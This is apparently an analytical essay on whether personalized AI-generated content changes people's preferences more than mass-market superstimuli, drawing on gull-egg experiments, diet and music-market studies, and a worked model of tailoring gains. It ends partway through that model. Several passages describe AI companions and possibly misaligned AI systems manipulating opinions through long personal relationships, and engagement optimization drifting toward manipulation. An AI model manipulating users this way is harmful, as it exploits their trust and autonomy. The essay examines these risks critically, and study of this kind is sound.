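# Personalized AI-generated content compared with mass-market superstimuli as a cause of preference change

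## Superstimuli for everyone and content made for one person

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, exaggerates the features that trigger a response and draws a stronger response than the natural original. Biologists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century from experiments on birds, fish and insects. Later writers applied it to people, usually citing engineered snacks, slot machines and hit videos. These are mass-market superstimuli because a company offers one version to everyone and keeps it on the market if enough people buy or watch it.

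With generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, a system can make an item for one person, record that person's reaction, and use the reaction to make the next item. Companies have fitted products to groups of buyers for decades, and fitting them to one person in this way may differ only in degree, or it may differ in kind. It may also matter less than it seems, because a product can hold someone's attention for an evening without changing what they want afterward.

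### The gull's egg

The idea rests on the observation that animals react to only a small part of their surroundings. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that only a few features, which he called sign stimuli, trigger innate behaviour. A male stickleback defending its territory attacks a crude model with a red belly much more intensely than a lifelike one without red. Gulls will try to incubate all sorts of objects, provided they are rounded.

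Tinbergen also described how the features combine. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase a model most when it is dark, fluttering and nearby. They rarely chase a white model that glides past, but painting it dark or making it flutter increases the chases equally. The features seem to add up to a single total, and the strength of the response depends on that total.

If an animal reacts to a few features and adds them up, it could respond more strongly to an artificial object that has more of each feature than the natural one. The herring gull's response to eggs is the best worked-out case. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. A gull that finds an egg outside its nest will move it back in, so the experimenters could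 set out fake eggs and record which ones the bird retrieved.

Delius (1984) reviewed Baerends and Drent's *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*, which reports how gulls responded to dummy eggs with different features. Gulls preferred bigger dummies, across a range from half to twice the normal length. They also preferred egg shapes to cylinders and prisms, though by less than one might expect. Green was the best background colour, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. More speckles, smaller speckles and darker speckles all helped. The effects were additive, so the preferred features could be combined into a superstimulus: an egg of normal proportions, enlarged by half, painted green and covered in dense dark speckles. Gulls preferred this dummy to real eggs, even though plain imitations of natural eggs did worse than the originals, for reasons the monograph does not fully explain.

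(The museum's short account credits size and shape and plays down colour and dots. The monograph's rankings, as Delius reports them, have all four counting.)

A weaker preference for the normal, medium egg limited the gulls' general liking for larger ones, which Baerends and his colleagues attributed to fear of the largest dummies. They also noticed that a gull that had sat on a peculiar dummy afterwards preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless a strong spontaneous preference conflicted with this. The birds therefore learned a new preference by sitting on an odd egg, whereas the big green egg appealed to one they already had.

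Popular accounts more often use another of Tinbergen's experiments, in which gull chicks peck at the coloured patch on a parent's bill. Isegoria's *Human beings are susceptible to supernormal stimuli, too* describes chicks pecking harder at bigger painted spots. This experiment is less reliable evidence. *Tinbergen revisited*, a later replication, points out that people cite it as showing a preference for red, although chicks in the original data pecked more at a model with a black patch.

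### Selection by sales

Snack companies can develop superstimuli without a theory of sign stimuli. They sell many variants, drop the ones that fail, and copy the ones that sell, including rivals' products. After enough rounds, the surviving products will tend to have whatever features buyers respond to, even if no one involved can name them.

The feedback in this process is slow and coarse. In IFT's trade article *How Campbell Revved Up Its Innovation Engine*, the chief executive of the food company Campbell credits a batch of new flavours with raising sales of its Prego pasta sauce by 12% in one quarter, and its market share by 0.3%. Figures like these combine several flavours over three months, so Campbell can learn from them that it should make more of the same, but almost nothing about who liked which sauce or why.

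Howard Moskowitz, a psychologist who worked for food manufacturers, moved part of the search from the supermarket to the tasting room. In his method, food optimization, he made many versions of a recipe that differed in measured steps, had ordinary people rate them, and looked for the version with the highest ratings. When he did this for Prego in the early 1980s, he found more than one peak in the ratings. Tasters fell into three clusters, who liked their sauce plain, spicy or extra-chunky. About a third of Americans wanted the extra-chunky kind, which no supermarket sold. Prego brought one out, and according to the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, whose account is reproduced on the website Grandmother Africa, it "immediately and completely took over" the business. The Columbian's *Spaghetti emerges from the dark ages* repeats the story but also takes it from Gladwell, so it is not independent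 confirmation. The clusters matter more here than the sales, and they are a less surprising claim.

A hypothetical example shows why a company could miss such a cluster for years. Suppose a third of tasters give chunky sauce 9 out of 10 and the rest give it 4, while smooth sauce gets 5 from the chunk-lovers and 7 from everyone else. Smooth wins on average, 6.3 to 5.7, so a company with room for one sauce will sell smooth. Someone could fix this without AI by no longer averaging the scores, as long as there were enough chunk-lovers to make a separate sauce profitable.

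### Two baselines: a diet and a music market

There is less controlled evidence on how the products of this selection affect behaviour than their reputation suggests. The best-known trial concerns ultra-processed food, which is made industrially from cheap ingredients and additives and contains little whole food. For *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) housed ten men and ten women at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed meals and two weeks on unprocessed ones, in random order. The researchers matched the two menus for calories, sugar, sodium, fibre and nutrient balance, served about twice what each person needed, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

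Participants ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet, with a standard error of 106, and nearly all of the excess came from carbohydrate and fat. They gained 0.9 kg during the two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg during the two weeks on the other. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell gradually, but the gap was still 459 kcal a day in the final week of each diet.

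The same people did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. The difference was 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.1, so a sample of twenty could have missed a modest difference in liking. They did eat the ultra-processed meals faster. The menus were also less closely matched than they sound, because Hall and colleagues had dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks of the ultra-processed menu. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed food carried about 85% more energy per gram. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* argues that energy density and eating rate are a better explanation than exceptional tastiness. On that reading, the food is a superstimulus for eating, since it makes people eat more, even though it isn't exceptionally pleasurable.

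Later trials mostly found effects in the same direction, but smaller. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review, covers trials of roughly 10 to 55 people lasting between two days and eight weeks, and concludes that they converge on unfavourable short-term effects. In the largest, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, 55 adults in England were assigned to eight weeks on each kind of diet, both following national guidelines. They lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. However, *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes a trial in 43 young men that found no significant difference in energy intake. The 508 kcal is probably best taken as the effect mass-market food can have when people are offered nothing else, since Hall's participants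 could not choose their menu and did not pay for it.

People choose songs, films and videos partly because other people have, which is mostly not true of food. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants in their own "world" had downloaded each song. Each of the eight worlds had the same songs, started with zero downloads and had no contact with the others, so the researchers could compare eight separate histories of the same songs' popularity.

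The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement with the counts beside them. In the second, the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the crowd's choices much harder to overlook. Each version had about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the group without counts.

A song's success in a world was its share of all downloads there. Unpredictability was the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds, across all 28 pairs, so a song that did equally well everywhere would score zero. Inequality was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song takes everything. Seeing other people's choices raised both. All eight worlds were more unequal than the group without counts in both experiments, and the ranked list raised inequality and unpredictability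 further. The best songs, as judged by the people who chose without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, Watts recalls that one song finished first of 48 in one world and fortieth in another.

Part of the explanation may be that the median participant listened to only one song. When people sample so few songs, much of a download count's effect comes from determining which songs they play in the first place.

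*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the effect by showing newcomers a false popularity ranking that inverted the real one. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. MIT News reports that researchers at the MIT Media Lab later reanalyzed data from the original experiment and found what they consider a clear quantitative indicator of quality.

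A hit is a poor guide to which stimulus is strongest. A different song might win if the market were rerun, so market selection must miss some strong items and promote some lucky ones. A better search method could therefore improve somewhat on the market. But part of a hit's appeal comes from its popularity, and a song that only one person will ever hear has no download count to add to its appeal.

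### From one version for all to one version each

Recommender systems, the software that decides what a video site or shop shows each visitor, provide a convenient notation in which f(u, i) is the predicted response of person u to item i. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a conventional recommender as one that computes this score for every item in a fixed candidate set and shows the person the few that score highest. The same f can be used to describe four steps.

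1. One version for everyone. The producer keeps the item with the highest average of f across all buyers, and people with unusual tastes put up with it.
2. Segments. The producer makes a version for each cluster, as Prego did. One item no longer has to suit everybody, but each cluster has to be large enough to repay the cost of its own version.
3. Personalized selection. A recommender picks for each person from items that already exist. Group size stops mattering on the receiving side, since showing someone an obscure video costs no more than showing a popular one. The catalogue is now the limit: the system cannot show what nobody has made.
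4. Personalized generation with feedback. The system makes a new item for one person or a narrow group from data about them, then uses their reactions in making the next. This loosens the limit of the catalogue. The search runs over whatever the generator can produce, and the delay between a reaction and a new item can shrink from a financial quarter to minutes.

At the fourth step, f is usually a reward model, which is trained to predict a human reaction and then used to choose outputs that score well or to train a model to produce them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued that the fundamental change is the move from ranking human-made videos to optimizing generated ones. Some optimized generated content is already in commercial use, including advertisements on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The label "generative recommendation" covers more than the fourth step. Hou and colleagues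 apply it to any recommender that uses a generative model at some stage, including one in which a language model only picks from existing items, which is still personalized selection.

The fourth step also combines two changes that an experiment can separate. Profile-based tailoring adapts content to facts known beforehand, such as a person's age, personality or stated views. Feedback-driven adaptation adjusts content in response to measured reactions. A chatbot that uses someone's personality test results but ignores all their replies is doing only profile-based tailoring. Sellers have long used feedback, and Prego's sales figures are an example, but those figures reflect the reactions of a population. A generator can use the reactions of the same person who will see the next item.

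How much tailoring can add to content's appeal depends on how much people's tastes differ. If people mostly agree on what is appealing, the best single version already captures most of the possible appeal. Tailoring can add only the part that is specific to each person.

### Engagement, opinion and preference

"Changing what people want" can refer to at least three outcomes, and most studies measure one of the two easier ones.

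Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Someone who used to watch ordinary clips for an hour each evening and now watches generated ones for ninety minutes has become more engaged. An opinion change is a change in what a person believes or approves of. If a reader rates her support for a new tax at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, then at 45 after talking to a chatbot, her opinion has moved by five percentage points (pp), the unit most persuasion experiments use to report results. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person wants or chooses. Someone's preference has shifted if they used to pick a film over short clips when both were available, but now pick the clips and still do so a month after the generated feed has gone.

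Any of the three can occur without the others. The viewer with the ninety-minute habit may drop it without regret when the service closes. The reader may support the tax a little more and never act on that view or think of it again.

Neither of the baseline studies measured a preference shift. Hall and colleagues measured how much people ate of the food they were given, which is use rather than preference. Their design does offer weak evidence about preference, since half the participants went from the ultra-processed diet straight to the unprocessed one. If two weeks of ultra-processed food had changed their appetites for some time afterwards, the order of the diets should have affected the gap in intake, but it had no significant effect. With twenty participants, only a large carry-over would have been visible. Salganik and colleagues let people take part in their music market only once,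 so they could show that a download count changes what someone picks today, but not whether it changes what that person likes next month. The gulls that sat on odd dummies and then sought them out are closer to a real preference shift than anything in either human study.

Before researchers can say that personalized generation changes preferences more than mass-market superstimuli do, they need to know how much the mass-market kind changes them, which is not obvious even for food. A fair comparison would take two similar groups and give everyone in the first the same items, chosen from the best that already exist. The second group would spend equal time with items generated for each member and adjusted to that member's reactions. The experimenters would then withdraw both sets of items, wait, and offer everyone a free choice. They would check whether the second group's choices had moved further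 from where they began than the first group's, and whether some of that movement was of a kind that no better-chosen mass-market item could have produced.

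## Why generation on demand might differ in kind, and the replies

Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI, argued that generation on demand differs in kind in a short 2025 post about Google's video generator Veo 3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes at length. A platform such as TikTok relies on people to make videos, at some expense, and to learn what viewers like, while its ranking software works out which video to show each viewer. Karpathy calls this arrangement "a very, very poor optimizer", though he concedes that it already works well enough to addict people.

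A platform can improve generated video more directly. A neural network is differentiable, which means engineers can calculate how a small change to any of its internal numbers would change its output. Gradient descent uses those calculations to adjust all the numbers at once towards a better score. Karpathy suggests that the score could be engagement, clicks on advertisements or even the dilation of viewers' pupils. He adds that rewriting the prompts may be powerful enough without changing the network.

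The argument has a gap, because the viewer, unlike the network, is not differentiable. Nobody can calculate how a slightly different frame would have changed the time a particular person spent watching. The platform has to train a reward model on past reactions and optimize against its predictions, which may be poor for videos unlike any in the training data. Testing prompts on real viewers avoids this problem but is slower and closer to what Prego did. Karpathy could still be right, but how fast a system learns what holds people's attention will depend mostly on how many reactions it can collect.

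The Algorithmic Bridge makes much stronger claims than Karpathy. It predicts video 10 or 100 times as addictive as today's, and viewing times of 12 hours a day instead of 3, without measurements to support either prediction.

### A larger search with a flawed target

The gull experiments suggest why a larger search might matter. No gull lays a green egg 50% larger than normal, so a bird choosing among real eggs would never have found the one it liked best, which experimenters had to make. Similarly, a recommender can only choose from what people have already filmed, while a generator can make videos that no one has filmed.

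Whether viewers benefit depends on the measure that guides the search. Suppose a platform wants to show clips that people are glad to have seen, but can only measure how long they watch. Among a few hundred clips by human creators, the one with the longest watch time is probably quite good. But billions of possible clips will include some that keep people watching for other reasons, such as a delayed answer to a question, and some of these may have longer watch times than any clip worth watching. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

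A larger search doesn't always find a worse winner, though. Suppose a clip's watch time is the sum of two independent parts, one due to its worth and one due to tricks. If both parts follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead over an average clip comes from its worth, however many clips the platform searches. A larger search would then find clips that are both more worthwhile and more manipulative. But if tricks have much more extreme outliers than worth does, nearly all of a record-breaking clip's lead comes from tricks, and it may be worth no more than an average clip. It isn't obvious which case describes video.

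In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gives reasons to expect machine learning to be good at this kind of search. Engaging or persuading someone can take only minutes, and developers can easily collect a lot of feedback on whether it worked. She calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, after which they could report their opinions. Developers who don't want to persuade anyone could get a similar result by training on customer feedback, since customers tend to reward a system that agrees with them.

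Barnes also argues that friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, but no campaign has the time to supply every voter with a friend. An AI companion could spend months with one person. She describes a companion, tailored to one individual, that after some months would have an even chance of forming an emotional bond and influencing that person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In estimates she called "very made-up", she gave a 30% probability that this would be technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning. She gave 15% to a much stronger system that half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying.

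### The catalogue and the cost of adding to it

Engineers at Kuaishou set out to build a recommender that isn't limited to existing videos. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a code for the video a person would want, with one part for content and another for style. Earlier recommenders used such codes to look up existing videos, but this one translates the code into instructions that AI agents use to produce a new video. In live tests on advertisements, it raised revenue by up to 1.87% over a strong existing recommender. That is a lot of money on a platform with 400 million daily users, but it is far less than a tenfold gain.

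The evidence on entertainment from late 2026 is mostly about companies' plans. *Google Wants to Make AI TV Shows Starring You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Google applied in May 2025 to patent a television channel of shows generated for one viewer. The shows would copy the genre, pacing and narrative structure of what the person watches most, and cast the viewer as the hero. The patent examiner rejected the application, but Google can still amend it or appeal, and the filing does not commit Google to building the channel. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2026 that its apps would soon be able to generate personalized content as well as recommend it.

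Sceptics doubt that the catalogue is much of a limit. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that false news is limited more by demand and attention than by supply. There is already far more of it than anyone reads, and the people who want it find it easily, so making it cheaper to produce should change little.

This applies only partly to entertainment. Simon and colleagues note that consumers of false news care more about the broad narrative than the particular story, so one item can easily replace another. Film viewers may be pickier. Prego's chunky sauce also shows that a large unmet demand can go unnoticed for years. But a gap that large is less likely on a video platform, which holds more than anyone could watch in a lifetime, than in a supermarket, which has room for only a few dozen sauces.

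Generation should also lower the cost of each new item. It more or less has for text, since a chatbot writes each reply for one reader. Video was still expensive in 2026. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video, in September 2025, but the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that it used too much computing power.

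Kuaishou's engineers likewise considered it infeasible to run the best video generators separately for hundreds of millions of people. They store finished videos by interest code, which spreads the cost of each video over everyone who can be shown it. This is closer to targeting market segments than to making a separate version for each person, though the segments can be very narrow. Each layer of the code has 8,192 possible values, so even one layer for content and one for style would allow about 67 million combinations.

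Simon and colleagues add that the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people, which generation does not reduce. This is a good reply for political campaigns, which have to buy their audience, but a weaker one for Google or Meta, whose users open their apps anyway.

### Feedback from one person

Long before generative AI, video platforms could detect within seconds that someone had swiped away. Chatbots already use reactions this quickly to make the next item, since each reply depends on the user's last message. Video generation is still too slow to do this for someone who is scrolling. Kuaishou makes user feedback the main objective in training its system, but a new video takes minutes to generate.

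Optimizing against pupil dilation is even further off. Data Skeptic's podcast episode *Eye Tracking in Recommender Systems* introduces the first eye-tracking dataset designed for research on recommenders. The dataset concerns how people look over rows of titles like those on Netflix, not how to adjust a film in response to its viewer's eyes.

Fast feedback also helps with some goals more than others. A platform can learn in seconds whether a clip held someone's attention, but it must wait at least a month to learn whether a new preference lasts that long. Barnes makes a related point about persuasion, that people may not believe what they say just after a conversation, and that evidence of lasting changes in behaviour is harder to collect. Developers can therefore optimize for engagement much faster than for a preference shift, so if generated content does shift preferences, the shift may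 well be a side effect.

Even when the goal is engagement, the metric used to measure it can mislead. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, deleted TikTok after scrolling for three hours one Saturday, a session that would have counted as high engagement by watch time.

Most of what platforms learn from experiments is about groups of users. The forum post *Aransentin's Shortform* predicts how they might eventually tailor content to individuals. An automatic optimizer would adjust a generator's settings, such as colour saturation or cuteness, and keep each change that raised engagement in a test. Separate optimizers could serve subgroups, such as American girls aged 16 to 18, and later single users.

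The last step is limited by how little data one person produces. Suppose people watch a clip for 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and a tweak adds one second. A standard test needs about 6,300 clips with the tweak and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone who watches 200 clips a day would take two months to supply them, whereas a million such viewers would take seconds. A tweak that adds five seconds needs only about 500 clips in total, or two and a half days of one person's viewing. Tests on one person can therefore find that person's strong peculiarities, but not the many small improvements that a platform can find by testing on a crowd.

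Recommenders get around this by learning from similar people, and generators can do the same. A person's own reactions then mainly show whom they resemble, which helps much more with tastes they share with others than with tastes unique to them. Appeal also fades with repetition. A generator can always replace a stale item with a new one, but the reactions it collected two months ago may reflect a taste the person has since lost.

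Simon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models held no direct information about their users, which severely limited personalization. This objection is weaker now, because Google, as Yildirim notes, can draw on Gmail, Maps, Search and YouTube. Still, most of that information is suited to profile-based tailoring, and Google could not learn from it how someone reacts to a kind of content they have never seen.

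### Pleasing many people at once

The makers of a film for millions can't afford to lose too many viewers, so they cut obscure jokes and slow scenes that a few people would have loved. Content generated for one person doesn't require that compromise. Chatbots already tailor their output to one person, and Google's proposed channel would do the same for television.

Content generated for one person lacks the popularity that helped draw listeners to songs in the artificial music market. Shapiro (2026), in *Infinite Content*, a draft book about AI and the media, expects every work to become endlessly adaptable but suspects that many people will want the standard version, perhaps most of the time.

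Sora's short history offers some evidence of the same thing. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* describes how the developers added "cameos", which let people insert themselves into generated videos, without expecting much of them. When staff tried the feature, cameos took over the internal feed within days. These were about as personal as videos can be, but people were posting them where their colleagues would see them. A show starring a viewer who watches it alone would lose that part of the appeal. (Staff playing with a new toy are, admittedly, an odd sample.)

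### Resistance to influence

Sceptics generally argue that people are hard to influence, whatever the technology. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another experiment exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. Commercial advertising is not much more effective, as raising spending by 1% typically raises sales by about 0.1%. Simon and Altay explain such results by arguing that people are not gullible, because they trust their own beliefs and experience over what others tell them and choose sources they already agree with.

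Barnes accepts much of this. She thinks the effects of persuasion on social media are probably overblown, and expects evolution to have left few easy ways for strangers to manipulate people in short encounters. She disagrees with the sceptics about long, personal interaction, where their evidence is much thinner. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside chatbots that form relationships with people as "entirely speculative". By 2025, Simon and Altay listed human-AI relationships among the main arguments they had to answer. They also accept that conversations with language models can change people's opinions, but point out that researchers paid the participants to have those conversations.

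Resistance may also depend on recognizing an attempt at influence. Voters know what a campaign advertisement is for, whereas the gull had no reason to suspect a large egg. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a similar point about future AI systems: people will usually have good reason to trust them, unlike a salesman, so resistance depends on noticing that something is off. With entertainment, there may be nothing to notice. However, Simon and Altay observe that persuasion tends to fail when it runs against people's existing preferences. A system can avoid that resistance by giving people more of what they already want, but this does not yet amount to changing their preferences.

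### Content that nobody else sees

Even if personalized content turned out to be no stronger than a hit film, it would still be harder for other people to inspect. A parent can watch a mass-market cartoon, a critic can review it, and Hall and colleagues could serve supermarket food in a laboratory because the product was the same for everybody. If a system makes a video for one person and then discards it, no one else can watch, review or test it.

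Some of the safeguards the sceptics rely on work only if other people can see the content. Simon and Altay expect people to keep communication broadly honest by holding each other accountable, sharing information about reputations and punishing liars. They argue that a news source that used AI to mislead its audience would not survive being exposed by its competitors. But competitors can't expose an item they never see, and someone who is the only person to receive a misleading item may not know there is anything to report.

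Recommender feeds are already partly private because each person sees a different sequence, but others can still find every video on the platform. When a system generates content on demand, the content itself can be private too. Researchers could pose as users, but they would see only what the system makes for the users they pretend to be.

A sceptic could reply that people have always influenced each other in private conversation, and that a door-to-door salesman leaves no public record either. That is true, but a salesman can visit only so many homes, whereas one company could hold millions of private conversations with the same aim. The company can also keep complete logs, which a salesman cannot, so a regulator or court could in principle inspect this influence more thoroughly than ordinary talk. Whether anyone does depends on the company's choices and the law.

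### What each side predicts

If Karpathy is right, content optimized against people's reactions should hold attention much better than the best item from a large human-made catalogue. If feedback from the individual is an important part of that advantage, the advantage should grow as the system collects more of that person's reactions, and it should be larger than the advantage from tailoring content to a profile. Barnes's argument implies that short exchanges will have modest effects on people's opinions and on their attachment to an AI companion, and that months with the companion will have larger ones.

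If the sceptics are right, personalization will add little to a good message or video made for everyone. Where generated content does better, most of the gain should come from its quality or from what the system has learned about people in general. Its advantage should shrink as the novelty wears off, and shrink further when people can ignore it or choose something their friends are watching.

Neither side has made a precise prediction about preference shifts. Karpathy's argument is about attention, and Barnes's is mainly about opinions and trust. If their arguments extend to preferences, personalized content should change people's later free choices more than the best shared content does. The sceptics would expect no difference, or one too small to matter. Personalized content could also greatly increase engagement without changing later choices, in which case Karpathy would be right about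 attention and the sceptics would be right about preferences.

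## How much tailoring can add: a worked model

Karpathy and the sceptics disagree about how large the effect of tailoring is, and a small model can show what its size depends on. The model estimates how much a person will like the best item a company can offer, given how much the company knows about that person. It is an illustration with convenient numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a platform's data.

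Suppose an item's appeal to a person is S + P. S, the shared part, is the same for everyone, while P, the private part, differs from person to person. Across items, S and P are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances s² and p².

A company that has n items and must offer everyone the same one should pick the item with the highest S. The private part of that item's appeal pleases some people and puts off others, and averages zero across people. The item's expected appeal is therefore s·M(n), where M(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

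If the company knows everyone's taste perfectly, it can instead pick the item with the highest S + P for each person. The sum has a standard deviation of √(s² + p²), so the expected appeal rises to √(s² + p²)·M(n). A real system can only predict P. If its prediction has a correlation of r with P, it accounts for a fraction r² of the private variance, and the expected appeal is √(s² + r²p²)·M(n).

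There is no simple exact formula for M(n). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works for up to 100 million draws. For a million draws it gives about 4.87, very close to the true value of 4.86. With a million items and taste split equally, so that s² = p² = 0.5, the results are:

| Prediction of private taste | Expected appeal of the best item | Gain over one item for everyone |
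|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 3.44 | 0% |
| Weak (r = 0.3) | 3.59 | 4% |
| Moderate (r = 0.5) | 3.84 | 12% |
| Strong (r = 0.9) | 4.62 | 35% |
| Perfect (r = 1) | 4.86 | 41% |

Weak predictions add very little, because the gain depends on the square of r. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the private variance. Profile-based tailoring has mostly had small effects in experiments, so it probably belongs near the low-r end of the table.

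### Diminishing returns to more content

Adding items helps little. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as an upper bound on M(n), and this bound grows slowly. The best of 10,000 draws averages about 3.85 and the best of 10 billion about 6.45, so a million times as many draws raises the average maximum by only about two thirds.

If the company in the example went from a million items to a billion, M would rise from 4.86 to about 6.1, a gain of 25%. It could get the same gain from its original million items by predicting private taste with a correlation of 0.75. It would need a catalogue of nearly 200 billion items for a single item shown to everyone to match perfect tailoring from the original million.

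The sceptics are right that expanding an already big catalogue adds little, at least if the new items resemble the old ones. But the same arithmetic allows for a large gain from knowing the person.

The table also overstates mass-market appeal, because its figures depend on the company finding the item with the highest S. In Salganik's music experiment, popularity was an unreliable guide to shared appeal. If the company's estimate of S has a correlation of only 0.7 with the true value, the item it offers everyone has an expected appeal of 2.41 instead of 3.44. Estimating S perfectly would raise this by 43%, about as much as perfect tailoring adds in the table. A platform could achieve some of that gain by running better experiments on its users as a group, while still showing everyone the same item.

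### How much of taste is private

The gain from perfect tailoring depends only on the private share of taste, p²/(s² + p²). To measure this share, researchers have people rate the same items twice. If someone rates a picture higher than other people do, the difference could come from a private preference or a careless answer, but only a private preference should show up again in the second rating.

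The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this method on faces in 2006. He divided the variation in ratings into differences between faces that raters agreed on, differences that were peculiar to one rater and recurred, and noise. According to Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, he found that shared and private taste contributed about equally. Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their colleagues reached a similar figure in 2015 with an online test that drew more than 35,000 people. Medical News Today reports their estimate that any one person agrees with others about facial attractiveness roughly 50% of the time and disagrees roughly 50%. (This is a loose way of describing shares of variance.)

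Leder and colleagues applied Hönekopp's method to art as well. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Half the women rated according to their own taste, and their private share was 74% for the artworks and 36% for the faces. The other half rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. Their private share was still 68% for the artworks and 27% for the faces, so even when people tried to report the general taste, they disagreed about what it was.

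With these shares, the model's gain from perfect tailoring is 25% for faces and nearly 100% for abstract art. The gain from tailoring based on a weak prediction (r = 0.3) is about 3% for faces and 12% for art.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared how much people agreed about five kinds of image, using different participants for each kind. They then had one group rate both landscapes and building exteriors, and again found more agreement about the landscapes. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, used the open data to recalculate the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. It was 0.31 for artworks, 0.38 for building exteriors, 0.40 for interiors, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.85 for faces. Squaring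 these gives the approximate shared part of a person's ratings, which is 10% for art, 36% for landscapes and 72% for faces. The remainder includes noise, so the private share of taste in art must be somewhat below 90%.

When people had to make an effort to see images, they again agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes this second task in the same research, in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen. The task provides a check on the ratings, which might be a poor guide to what people will make an effort to see.

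Everyday photographs seem to fall in the middle. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, had 757 people rate the beauty of 900 photos of animals, objects, people and scenes, and had a smaller group rate 90 of them twice. They attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to noise, which suggests that taste is three-quarters private. But they get these figures by squaring the correlation between pairs of individuals. In the S + P model, the correlation between two people's tastes is already s²/(s² + p²), the shared share, and squaring it makes taste look more private than it is. Without the squaring, their data put the private share at about half. (Squaring is correct for Vessel's figures, because those compare a person with an average, in which other people's private tastes have mostly cancelled out.)

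Results from twins are broadly similar. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, reanalysed ratings that Germine's team had collected from Australian twins. Differences between individuals made up 69% of the total variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These figures include differences in how generously people rate everything, which don't help a company choose between items.

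The private share also depends on which items the researchers choose. Hönekopp warned that a set of very similar items can exaggerate private taste, because the items differ little in the qualities people agree on. This may be why the private share for faces is half in his study and at most 28% in Vessel's. On a platform full of amateur clips, quality varies enormously, and most people will agree that a blurry video with no sound is bad. If a generator instead makes everything equally polished, S will vary less, and private taste will account for more of the remaining differences.

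People don't always agree about landscapes either. In *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), 129 people, mostly Japanese and Chinese, each rated more than 200 artworks, 200 fashion photos and 200 one-minute clips of someone walking through a landscape. Agreement between people was low for all three, at 0.19 for fashion, 0.23 for the landscape clips and 0.24 for art. When people rated the same item again, their two ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. Together, these figures imply that very roughly 60% of stable taste was private.

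An equal split is therefore a reasonable starting point for the model, though most of the evidence comes from still pictures. Bruder and colleagues found that 62 listeners had highly individual preferences among 22 trained singers, whether they sang lullabies, pop songs or opera. None of these studies covers stories, games or conversation.

### What one person's reactions reveal

A system has to learn P from the person's reactions. Suppose each reaction equals the person's true private taste plus random noise, and the noise has v times the variance of the taste. Averaging k reactions divides the noise variance by k, so the squared correlation between the average and the truth is

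r² = k/(k + v).

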